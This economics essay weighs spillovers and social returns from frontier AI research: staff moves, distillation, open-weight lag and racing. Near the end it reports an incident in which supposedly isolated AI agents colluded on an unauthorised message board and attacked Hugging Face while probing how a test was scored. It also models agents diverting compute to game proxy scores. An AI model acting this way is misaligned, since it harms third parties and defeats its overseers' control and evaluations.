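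The clauses may matter less than the debate about them suggests. A study cited by Wang and colleagues found that executives who sign one are only about 1.8% less likely to leave in a given year. That may not hold for researchers, though, and a clause can also discourage rivals from making an offer.

Trade-secret law lets a researcher change jobs but not take confidential documents, code or specific secret methods with her. To win a case, the old employer has to identify the secret and show that somebody took or used it improperly. That is much easier with a copied file than with a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running, which a rival may value more. The employer also has to rule out that the rival found the method itself or worked it out from a released model. In Pakes and Nitzan's model, the risk of a lawsuit makes leaving less attractive, so it reduces the bonus needed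 to keep somebody even if no case reaches court. The threat may also stop some moves that would have involved no secrets.

### What the estimates leave out

The studies of IT and AI workers do not show how much knowledge passes between frontier developers. Wang and colleagues' data end in 2023, before the largest pay offers. Their hiring companies are all publicly listed, so the data can capture gains to Alphabet and Microsoft but not to OpenAI or Anthropic. An average over thousands of companies, most of which only use AI, may also be a poor guide to the few that build the most capable models.

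If frontier research worked like IT in Tambe and Hitt's data, a developer would gain another 20 to 30 cents from research at the companies it hired from for every dollar it gained from its own. The real figure could be higher, because a handful of developers work on nearly the same problem and a method that works at one will often work at another. It could also be lower, because a new method is of little use without the compute to apply it, and because developers bidding for researchers pass much of the gain on to them.

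A direct estimate of what rivals gain would compare how soon developers began using a method, depending on whether they had hired someone who knew it. The dates needed for this are usually secret, and the comparison could mislead because a developer that has already decided to use a method will look for people who know it. Job moves that the new employer did not cause would be more informative. For example, Meta's cuts in October 2025 put several hundred AI staff on the market at a time that no rival chose, although Meta chose whom to let go and probably kept those it valued most.

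## What rivals learn from released models

A rival can learn a good deal from a competitor's model without hiring anyone who built it. The release shows that a result is possible, published details may be enough to rebuild the method, and the rival can train its own model on the released model's outputs.

### Learning that a method works

Suppose a research project would cost a rival $100 million and earn it $300 million if it worked. The rival gives it a one-in-five chance, so it expects to earn $60 million and does not start. Then another developer releases a model with the ability the project aimed for. The rival raises its estimate to four in five, expects to earn $240 million, and goes ahead, although it still knows nothing about the method. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. The first developer cannot sell the model without revealing that the ability is achievable.

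Reasoning models spread quickly after OpenAI released o1, but the speed is hard to interpret. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier, so its real lead would have been longer. Anthropic may also have been working on the same idea already, in which case it learned little from the announcement.

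### Rebuilding the method

In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or the training methods, which became public only on the day the team's paper came out. According to Epoch AI, the team's system scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute to train.

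DeepSeek may have saved much more compute with R1, one of the reasoning models that followed o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that training o1 took ten times as many. That guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little compute in the later stages of training.

Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute. It cites a study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2% to 3%, though it warns that the figures are not directly comparable. Leading companies can also learn from smaller rivals. DeepSeek developed MLA and GRPO, two methods for building and training models more efficiently, and any larger company can use them. Some methods save more at larger scale, as did the Transformer, the design behind today's language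 models, so a leader can gain more from an idea than the company that published it.

Epoch AI asks whether copying lets smaller developers catch up, but a method can save developers a lot of money without helping smaller ones catch up. Suppose a small developer publishes a method that halves the cost of training. Its own $100 million training run then costs $50 million, and a leader's $1 billion run costs $500 million. The leader still spends ten times as much, but the two companies together save $550 million, and $500 million of that is a spillover from the small developer to the large one.

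### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In the original sense, the "student" model learns from the probability that the "teacher" gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so a rival has to use a looser version, in which it sends the teacher many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers.

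DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models based on Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives their scores, as Epoch AI lists them, on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses to produce each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
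|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

With about a fifth of the teacher's active parameters, the 7B student keeps 95% of its score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. A saving measured on one benchmark therefore says little about the saving on a broad range of skills. Epoch AI looked for evidence with wider coverage and found two rough examples:

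- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on its contribution.
- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models that OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

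One example measures training data and the other measures parameters, and neither converts easily into compute. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it. A threefold saving, for instance, would leave a gap of about 3.3-fold.

It gives three reasons for caution. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted but worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. Developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. And the leaders can withhold their strongest models from rivals.

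Data for distillation is cheap. Distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. At $10 per million tokens, MiniMax would have paid Anthropic about $1 million. That price covers the cost of running Claude and some margin, but it does not reflect what the answers are worth as training data, and the spillover is their value above the price.

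The figure for MiniMax is based on Anthropic's allegation, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the same post, Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate technique that developers routinely use on their own models. China's commerce ministry also described distillation as neutral and common across the industry when it rejected American complaints, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

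Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents and found that distillation of American models had moved from research into ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article adds that distillation is not illegal, and that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

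### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most leading open-weight models come from companies with much less compute than the frontier developers, so the lag between these models and the best closed ones is a common measure of how quickly capabilities spread.

For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far back it had to go to find a time when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. The average had been three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

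Government testers have made their own comparisons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated a model by Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for the same field. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days between an open-weight release and the first public closed model with the same score.

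| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026, hacking tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
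| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, on release in December 2026 | 175 days |

Part of the spread comes from when the lag is measured. The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day until a better one appears, so it is shortest on release day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The choice of benchmark also matters. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading developers do not always release their best models.

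Open-weight models lag the leaders by less than compute alone would predict. Leaders' training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year, and price-performance improves by about 50% a year, so a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute has roughly as much as the leader had 17 months earlier. Open-weight models are mostly two to eight months behind. Better methods must account for much of the difference, unless benchmarks greatly overstate how capable open-weight models are.

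The lag between the leading models and open-weight ones does not show where open-weight developers got their better methods. They may have invented them, read about them, hired people who knew them or distilled them from a rival's model. Measuring the spillover requires knowing how long the lag would have been if the leaders had released nothing. With an actual lag of four months, the releases saved eight months if the lag would otherwise have been twelve, but only one if it would have been five.

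A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Epoch AI's figures support the weaker claim that distillation probably helps Chinese companies a lot, alongside their own research and compute. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady gap between Chinese and American models to a roughly steady gap in compute.

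### The falling price of a given capability

The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls much faster than the price of compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

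The score enters on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and β₂ is the rate at which the price falls for a given score. Gundlach and colleagues mainly used models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and found that the price fell about five- to tenfold a year. Chip price-performance grew by about 49% a year. A task that costs $1.00 today would cost $0.10 to $0.20 in a year at the first rate, and $0.67 if only chips improved.

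Gundlach and colleagues also separated some of the causes of falling prices. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so cloud companies compete to offer it, which limits their margins. Price falls among these models should therefore reflect costs more closely. They then divided these price falls by the improvement in hardware, which they assumed cut costs by 30% a year.

| Yearly fall in price at a given score | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
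|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Using the faster 49% hardware trend would lower the last row only to about 3.1-fold. The estimates are imprecise, with a 90% interval of 2.4- to 11.5-fold for the first figure in the table. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the data are too thin to rule out that the price didn't fall.

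Some of the remaining threefold fall in price surely comes from methods that spread between companies, but price data cannot separate that part from gains that stay within one company. Gundlach and colleagues label the whole threefold algorithmic progress, which they define broadly enough to include better training data, distillation and designs that use only part of a model for each token. When a developer finds a cheaper way to run its own model, or distils its large model into a small one for its own customers, the price of a given score falls even though no rival has learned anything.

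Much of the gap between the first two rows is probably a transfer. On AIME, prices fell 2.5 times as fast across all models as among open-weight ones, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to thinner margins on closed models. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Those prices reflect margins as well as efficiency, so they do not show how much compute the cheaper models saved.

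The falling price is for using models that already exist, whereas a rival that wants to build the next one faces rising costs. In the same data, the cost of running the best model available at each date rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length.

### Restricting access

Developers respond to copying by limiting what outsiders can see. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which made Claude's reasoning harder to extract, and separated its models more strictly from one another. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own service.

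Some companies have instead moved towards open models. Baidu, another Chinese company, gave up its commitment to closed models, at least for a time, after DeepSeek's success with R1. Amazon released Ergo with open weights in December 2026.

Closed developers also publish little about how they train. Epoch AI's database lists a confident figure for DeepSeek-R1's training compute, a speculative estimate for GPT-5's, and no figure for many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's later models. This secrecy makes a method harder to rebuild, but it does not prevent distillation, which needs only a model's outputs, or hide the fact that the method works.

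Restrictions on copying can raise or lower the social return, depending on whether the developer would have done the research without them. Suppose a method costs $100 million to develop and earns the developer $130 million if rivals cannot copy it. Rivals that copy it would save $120 million on their own experiments. If copying would cut the developer's earnings to $90 million, it invests only when it can prevent copying, so with the restriction society gains a method it would not otherwise have. If copying would cut earnings only to $110 million, the developer invests either way. The restriction then earns it another $20 million, mostly at its rivals' expense, and the rivals spend $120 million repeating its work.

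A developer that reserves its strongest model for a few customers stops distillation, but everyone else loses the use of the model. Keeping weights closed also prevents some things that AISI counts as benefits of open weights, such as running a model privately, adapting it to a particular task, and doing certain kinds of safety research.

Spillovers can be harmful when the capability is dangerous. Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Defenders benefit most from the lag between closed and open models if they can use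 the closed models themselves. A developer that restricts access mainly to protect its profits may lengthen the lag, but it receives no payment for the benefit to others.

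## Whether developers invest too little or too much

Cheaper chips, staff who change jobs and copied methods all suggest that developers invest too little in capability, because outsiders share the gains. Business stealing and the risk to bystanders point the other way. The wedge between the social and the private return on one more dollar is the sum of these effects:

wedge = customers' gains + knowledge spillovers − business stealing − unpriced risk ± price effects

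Price effects count only where they change how much people do of an activity that has its own gap between private and social value. In the earlier example of a $10 billion model, the terms sum to $3 billion before counting any harm to bystanders. Nobody has measured these terms for a frontier developer, but economists have measured several of them for ordinary firms.

### How much innovators keep

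Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovating firms kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. He compared productivity growth in American business between 1948 and 2001 with the extra profits that innovation brought. Innovators captured about 7% of the value at first, and their profit then fell by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up. On an innovation that saves the economy $100 million a year, the innovator would earn $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and $2.3 million in the sixth.

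A firm that captures only 2.2% of an innovation's social value will still fund some worthwhile projects. If an innovation costs $1 million and is worth $100 million to society, the firm earns $2.2 million and goes ahead. If it is worth $40 million, the firm would earn only $880,000 and turns it down, so society loses an innovation worth 40 times its cost.

AI developers may keep more at first, since the best closed models sell at much higher prices than open-weight ones. Their advantage probably fades faster, because open-weight models tend to match the best closed models within two to eight months. These differences have opposite effects, and the 2.2% figure averages very different products over half a century, so it is a poor guide to any one industry.

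### Telling knowledge spillovers from business stealing

When one firm does more research, another may gain by learning from it or lose by facing a stronger competitor. A simple comparison of the two firms mixes these effects. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by measuring how close firms are in technology, based on the fields they patent in, and in the product market, based on the industries they sell in. For example, IBM and a chip maker can be close in technology but compete for few customers.

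The measure of closeness in technology uses the share s of each firm's patents in each field:

closeness of A and B = Σ(s_A × s_B) / √(Σs_A² × Σs_B²)

If firm A has half its patents in chips and half in software, and firm B has all of its patents in software, their closeness is 0.5 / √0.5, or about 0.71. If B has built up $10 billion of research, it adds $7.1 billion to the pool of research that A can learn from. The same calculation using each firm's shares of sales across markets, instead of its patents, gives a second pool made up of research by A's competitors.

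Bloom and colleagues also had to rule out the possibility that a promising technology had led all the firms in a field to spend more and do better at the same time. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research, which raise some firms' spending for reasons unrelated to the technology. They found that knowledge spillovers clearly outweighed business stealing, and that the social return was at least twice the private return. Smaller firms produced lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches, where fewer other firms can use what they learn.

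Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and 1,985 American companies, compared with 705 in the original study. The table shows their main estimates as the effect of a 10% larger pool of other firms' research. The figures in brackets are estimated using the tax changes.

| Who does 10% more research | Effect on a firm's market value | Effect on what it produces from the same inputs |
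|---|---|---|
| Firms close in technology | +3.1% (+1.0%) | +2.3% (+2.8%) |
| Firms close in the product market | −0.8% (−0.8%) | About zero (about zero) |

Research by competitors lowers a firm's market value but does not make it any less productive. That fits business stealing.

Lucking and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar of research has a social return of 58 cents a year and a private return of 14 cents. Their figures imply that only 3 or 4 of the 58 cents come from the investor's own higher productivity, and the other 54 or so from higher productivity at other firms. Roughly 10 of the investor's 14 cents must therefore be profit taken from rivals (business stealing). Firms still do too little research, because the productivity gains to other firms are worth about five times as much as that profit.

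The evidence on market value is weaker than these totals suggest. When the estimate uses the tax changes, the gain in market value from technologically close firms falls by two-thirds. Lucking and colleagues suspect that good news about a technology had inflated the simpler estimate. The effect on productivity, which matters more for the social return, does not shrink.

The gap between social and private returns does not seem to be closing. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the social return rose from three times the private return to four times. Lucking and colleagues also find that, in the ten years around the dot-com boom, knowledge spillovers to market value were about 48% larger and losses to rivals about 38% smaller than in the late 1980s. If the AI boom resembles that one, the case that developers invest too little is stronger than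 the average suggests.

### A calculation for the whole economy

Studies of firms can miss benefits that arrive decades later or in distant industries. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid this by comparing all spending on research with all growth in productivity. They imagine that a country stops innovating for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but reaches every later level of income a year late. The ratio of benefits to costs is

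(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r the discount rate and x/y the share of national income that goes on research. For the United States, g is about 1.8% and x/y about 2.7%. At a discount rate of 5%, a year of research brings benefits worth 36% of a year's income for 2.7% of it, or about $13 per dollar. Jones and Summers describe the result as over $10.

The calculation already counts failed projects and research duplicated across firms, since x includes their costs. Business stealing cancels out because it does not raise national income. Waste of this kind could reverse the average result only if it were several times larger than the growth figures allow.

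Some growth also comes from new businesses, experience and investment in machines, and research can take years to pay off. If research caused only half of the growth and its benefits arrived ten years late, the $13 would fall to about $4. Jones and Summers make similar adjustments and still find high returns. They also list reasons the baseline may be too low, including gains in health and benefits to other countries.

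Jones and Summers's figure is an average return on all research, whereas the wedge between private and social returns concerns the next dollar invested. If each extra project is a little worse than the last, the next dollar earns less than the average, which is why they estimate the two separately. National income also reflects only harm that has already happened, so a technology with a small chance of causing a very large accident would look excellent in these figures until the accident occurred.

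### Whether the results apply to AI

The firm studies cover listed companies that patent. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed in the years studied, and AI knowledge spreads mostly through staff, publications and released models. Patent records would therefore be a poor measure of how close two frontier developers are.

Frontier developers are probably close in both senses, since they use similar methods to sell similar products. Suppose a developer's competitors and the firms it learns from are the same companies, and they all do 10% more research. The simpler estimates imply that the developer's market value rises by 3.1% because of what it learns and falls by 0.8% because of stronger competition. With the tax-based estimates, the gain is 1.0% and the loss is 0.8%, so the two nearly cancel. Society may still gain, because customers and firms in other industries also learn from the research.

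Pharmaceuticals may be a better comparison for frontier AI than the average industry. Lucking and colleagues report that Bloom and colleagues found more business stealing in pharmaceuticals than in computer hardware or medical devices, arguably because companies develop "me-too" drugs that resemble a competitor's. AI developers seem to do something similar, since several released reasoning models within months of o1. However, copies of a drug or a model also lower prices for customers.

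These returns also apply only to research. Much of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend on data centres buys chips for serving customers, and serving customers produces little new knowledge. Developers do use a great deal of compute for experiments, which counts as research. The firm estimates also come from tax changes that shifted spending only modestly, whereas the four companies nearly doubled theirs in a year. Nobody knows whether the extra spending produces as much knowledge per dollar as the earlier spending.

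### The research wedge in GATE

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI tries to model how AI investment affects the whole economy. Spending on chips and on research into better hardware and software produces "effective compute", which counts both the number of operations and how well algorithms use them. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of work tasks. That raises output, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI.

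A hypothetical planner chooses how much to consume, save and invest to maximise the value of households' consumption over time. In the basic version of the model, the planner counts every benefit of research, so investment is at the right level by construction. An optional add-on makes the planner "myopic", meaning it ignores part of the benefit that research brings to others. Users set the gap between private and social returns themselves, and the planner then invests too little.

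Suppose the planner counts only 14 of every 58 cents of benefit, as an ordinary firm would in Lucking and colleagues' estimates. The planner would then value a research project that costs $1 and brings society $3 at only 72 cents, and reject it. Repeated decisions like this would slow the growth of effective compute, which would slow automation and leave less output to reinvest.

GATE can show how much a given wedge would slow AI down, but it provides no evidence that the wedge exists. Epoch AI chose a single planner to avoid assumptions about how AI companies compete, so the model includes neither business stealing nor a race between rivals. The add-on describes a planner who undervalues research, so it does not test whether developers invest too much.

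### Duplicated effort and racing

Jones and Summers list three forces that can lead firms to do too much research: business stealing, duplicated work, and the chance that using up easy ideas now makes later ones more expensive to find. Some duplication is useful, because a second attempt may succeed where the first fails.

Suppose a training method would be worth $500 million to society. Developers that discover it can earn a total of $400 million, shared equally if several succeed. Each attempt costs $100 million and has an even chance of success, independent of the others.

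| Number of attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds | Social value added by the last attempt | Expected earnings per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $250 million | $200 million |
| 2 | 75% | $125 million | $150 million |
| 3 | 88% | $63 million | $117 million |
| 4 | 94% | $31 million | $94 million |

Two attempts are best for society, since a third adds only $63 million in value and costs $100 million. A third developer still joins because it expects to earn $117 million, about $67 million of which the other two would otherwise have earned.

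Developers may invest too little if customers gain more. If the method were worth $2 billion to society and developers could still earn only $400 million, a fourth attempt would be worth $125 million, but only three developers would try. Duplication therefore leads to too much research mainly where developers capture most of the value. Extra attempts are worth less than the table shows if they are nearly identical, as they may be when developers hire from one another and read the same papers.

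Racing can waste money even if only one developer would ever succeed. Suppose a developer pays an extra $500 million to release a model two months sooner, which wins it contracts worth $800 million in profit that would otherwise have gone to a rival. The earlier release is worth $150 million to customers. The developer gains $300 million, but society loses $350 million because the $800 million is only a transfer from the rival.

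Lucking and colleagues warn that if rivalry outweighed knowledge spillovers, companies could enter an "arms race" and do too much research. They find that firms do spend more on research when their competitors do, but the effect is small. Their estimated elasticity of 0.054 implies that a 10% rise in competitors' research raises a firm's own research spending, relative to its sales, by about 0.5%, not the 5.4% given in their text. Frontier developers may react much more strongly, because a handful of companies compete for the same customers and investors.

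### Harm to third parties

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skills. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk (2026) investigated the incident for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

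Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test, but it bore part of the harm when the test went wrong. OpenAI bears some of the harm too, through damage to its reputation and possible legal claims. Whatever harm remains lowers the social return but not OpenAI's private return, so it reduces the wedge between them. One incident cannot show how large this effect is, because a developer's expected harm depends on how often such incidents happen and on much worse events that have not happened.

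### Why a small joint cut can help

The Hugging Face agents used computing capacity to chase a score, which is close to the problem that Pinter models. The unauthorised task in that model improves a proxy score, such as passing a test without writing software that works. An agent cares about both the score and its firm's profit, and it diverts capacity to the task until the two are in balance:

m × (profit lost by diverting one more unit) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

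where b is the diverted capacity, ψ the weight that the agent puts on the score, and b₀ a constant that sets how quickly extra diversion becomes less rewarding. The firm expects to keep a share m of its profit, because a disaster may destroy part of everyone's income. The probability of that disaster is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is total diversion by all agents and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.

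Falling wages limit diversion. If all agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their workers to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. The risk of disaster has the opposite effect, because it makes profit less certain but leaves the score unchanged. Heavy diversion becomes worthwhile if everyone expects it. With one set of parameters, Pinter finds three possible outcomes, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity.

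The gap between the social and private value of one more unit of capacity is then

β(k₀ − μ) + β(k − k₀) + β × q′(X) × x × ln ρ

Here β is the weight on future consumption and μ is the investor's extra profit as a share of total output. If all firms add a unit, output grows by a proportion k₀ when risk stays constant and k when risk responds, and total diversion rises by x. Each unit of diversion raises the probability of disaster by q′(X), and ρ is the share of income that survives a disaster.

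These terms measure the three consequences of expansion that each firm overlooks. The price effect of higher wages is β(k₀ − μ), and the incentive effect of a higher common risk is β(k − k₀). The last term is the direct effect of a more likely disaster, and it is negative because ln ρ is negative when ρ is below 1.

The size of the price effect depends on how much capacity agents divert. In the model, μ = γ / (a + (1 − r)S) and k₀ = γ / (a + (1 − γ)S), where a is useful capacity, S = b₀ + b, γ measures how strongly output depends on useful AI, and r is γ divided by one minus labour's share of income. Pinter's example with three outcomes uses γ = 0.2, a labour share of 0.4 and b₀ = 0.1, so r is one third. When agents divert 3% of capacity, k₀ is less than 2% below μ, so investors are nearly right. When they divert 87%, k₀ is 14% below μ, and the private calculation is clearly too optimistic.

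In a separate example, each firm installs one unit of capacity. The last increment costs 0.200 and benefits the investor by 0.200, but it benefits society by only 0.141. People would be best off if every firm installed 0.86 units, 14% less. No firm would make that cut alone, because one firm's cut would barely change wages or risk.

The result depends on each extra unit of diversion causing less than one further unit through higher risk, so that the feedback dies out. In the middle outcome of the first example, it causes more than one, and a small increase in capacity would help instead. If firms hire workers before the agent allocates capacity, the price effect disappears, but the two effects that work through risk remain.

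If owners could prevent all diversion, all three effects would be zero and private investment would be at the right level. The model leaves out business stealing and knowledge that leaks to rivals, so it shows how risk and prices can make the wedge negative, but not whether they outweigh the positive terms.

### Why a second sector can reverse the result

In Pinter's two-sector version, extra AI capacity in consumer devices makes software scarcer and more expensive, which draws software agents back to useful work. A device maker ignores this benefit because it goes to software firms and their customers.

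The table gives the results of Pinter's numerical example, in which sector 1 corresponds to software and sector 2 to devices.

| | Software | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity that agents divert | 61% | 0.25% |
| Change in total diversion per extra unit of capacity | +0.634 | −0.021 |
| Change in welfare per extra unit of capacity | −0.066 | +0.011 |
| Change in welfare per unit of a small charge on capacity | +0.029 | −0.007 |

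Device agents divert little capacity because their score soon stops improving, so nearly all new device capacity goes into useful work. The market therefore invests too much in software capacity and too little in device capacity. About 94% of the welfare gain from expanding device capacity comes from the price effect, and very little comes from lower risk.

A charge on device capacity alone would reduce welfare, but an equal charge on both sectors still raises it, because the gain in software exceeds the loss in devices. Pinter tried 27 combinations of the weights that agents put on their scores. More device capacity raised welfare in 25 of them, although it reduced total diversion in only 14, and the equal charge raised welfare in all 27. An equal charge of 10% of the average cost of installing more capacity produces a gain worth only about 0.05% of consumption.

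The reversal also requires that software and devices cannot easily replace each other. With a labour share of 0.4, the reversal disappears once the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch between the two, reaches 3.5, compared with 1 in the main example. Customers can switch between two chatbots far more easily than between software and a phone, so the reversal is more plausible for AI in different industries than for competing AI developers.

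### Parameters taken from language models

Data on how much capacity real AI agents divert are scarce, so Pinter asked language models for plausible values. Four models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each made three assessments of 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. The main questions were how strongly agents value the score, how likely a disaster would be if they diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain afterwards.

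Under the central answers, agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the yearly probability of a disaster is between 0.10% and 1.33%. Each of the twelve answers gives a single outcome, so the trap of heavy diversion does not appear. Pinter treats this part of the paper as exploratory.

The low diversion is mostly an assumption. Most of the assessments included a figure for the share agents would divert if there were no risk of disaster, and the model added only 0.006 to 0.126 percentage points to it. The probabilities of disaster are also close to what the language models supplied. One Claude assessment put the chance of disaster at 1% if agents diverted 10% of capacity. In the model, agents divert about 2%, and the probability falls in proportion, to 0.2%.

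The twelve answers are not independent measurements either. The four models probably learned from much of the same text, and the companies that built them are among those whose investment is in question. Pinter could not confirm exactly which versions of the models had answered. The models were also much less certain than their central answers suggest. Their upper estimates of the probability of disaster at 10% diversion ranged from 8% to 30%, and two of the 36 scenarios they proposed imply yearly probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

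### How much risk would change the answer

The firm studies give a rough idea of how large the risk would have to be to offset the benefits to others. Suppose that frontier developers spend $50 billion on research in a year, and that each dollar gives others a net gain of 44 cents, as it does for the average firm in Lucking and colleagues' data. Others would then gain $22 billion a year. If the same research added 0.22 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss would also be $22 billion, and the social return would equal the private return.

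Serious people disagree about whether the added risk is above or below 0.22 points, and the evidence cannot settle the question. Pinter's central probabilities lie on both sides of that figure, but they describe the total risk from AI agents, only part of which would come from one year's research. The 44 cents is also uncertain, since it could easily be higher for a method that every developer soon copies and could be negative for a training run whose main purpose is to release a model before a rival does.

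A method that makes training cheaper for everybody raises both the gains to outsiders and the risk to them. Research on preventing agents from diverting capacity also has knowledge spillovers, but it lowers the risk, so it is much more likely than capability research in general to have a social return above its private return.

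## How the price of compute affects spending on safety

Evidence on learning and chip research suggests that spillovers may eventually make compute cheaper for every developer. Developers could then spend the savings on making their models safer, more capable or both. More capable models may be harder to make safe, so spending more on safety does not guarantee a safer result. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice.

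Each developer in the model buys compute at a given price, and uses an amount Xp to improve performance and an amount Xs to improve safety:

performance = B × Xp^β

safety = A × Xs^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is. The other three constants are percentages:

- α is how well safety scales with compute. If safety compute rises by 1%, safety rises by α%.
- β is how well performance scales with compute, measured in the same way.
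- θ is how much performance erodes safety. If performance rises by 1%, safety falls by θ%.

Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so a developer with a safety of 9 avoids one nine times in ten. The developers compete for a single prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If any of them causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each pays a cost. A developer chooses the two amounts of compute that maximise

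(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) − spending on compute

A developer that spends more on safety also protects its rivals, and receives nothing for doing so.

### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Putting the first equation into the second gives

safety = (A / B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

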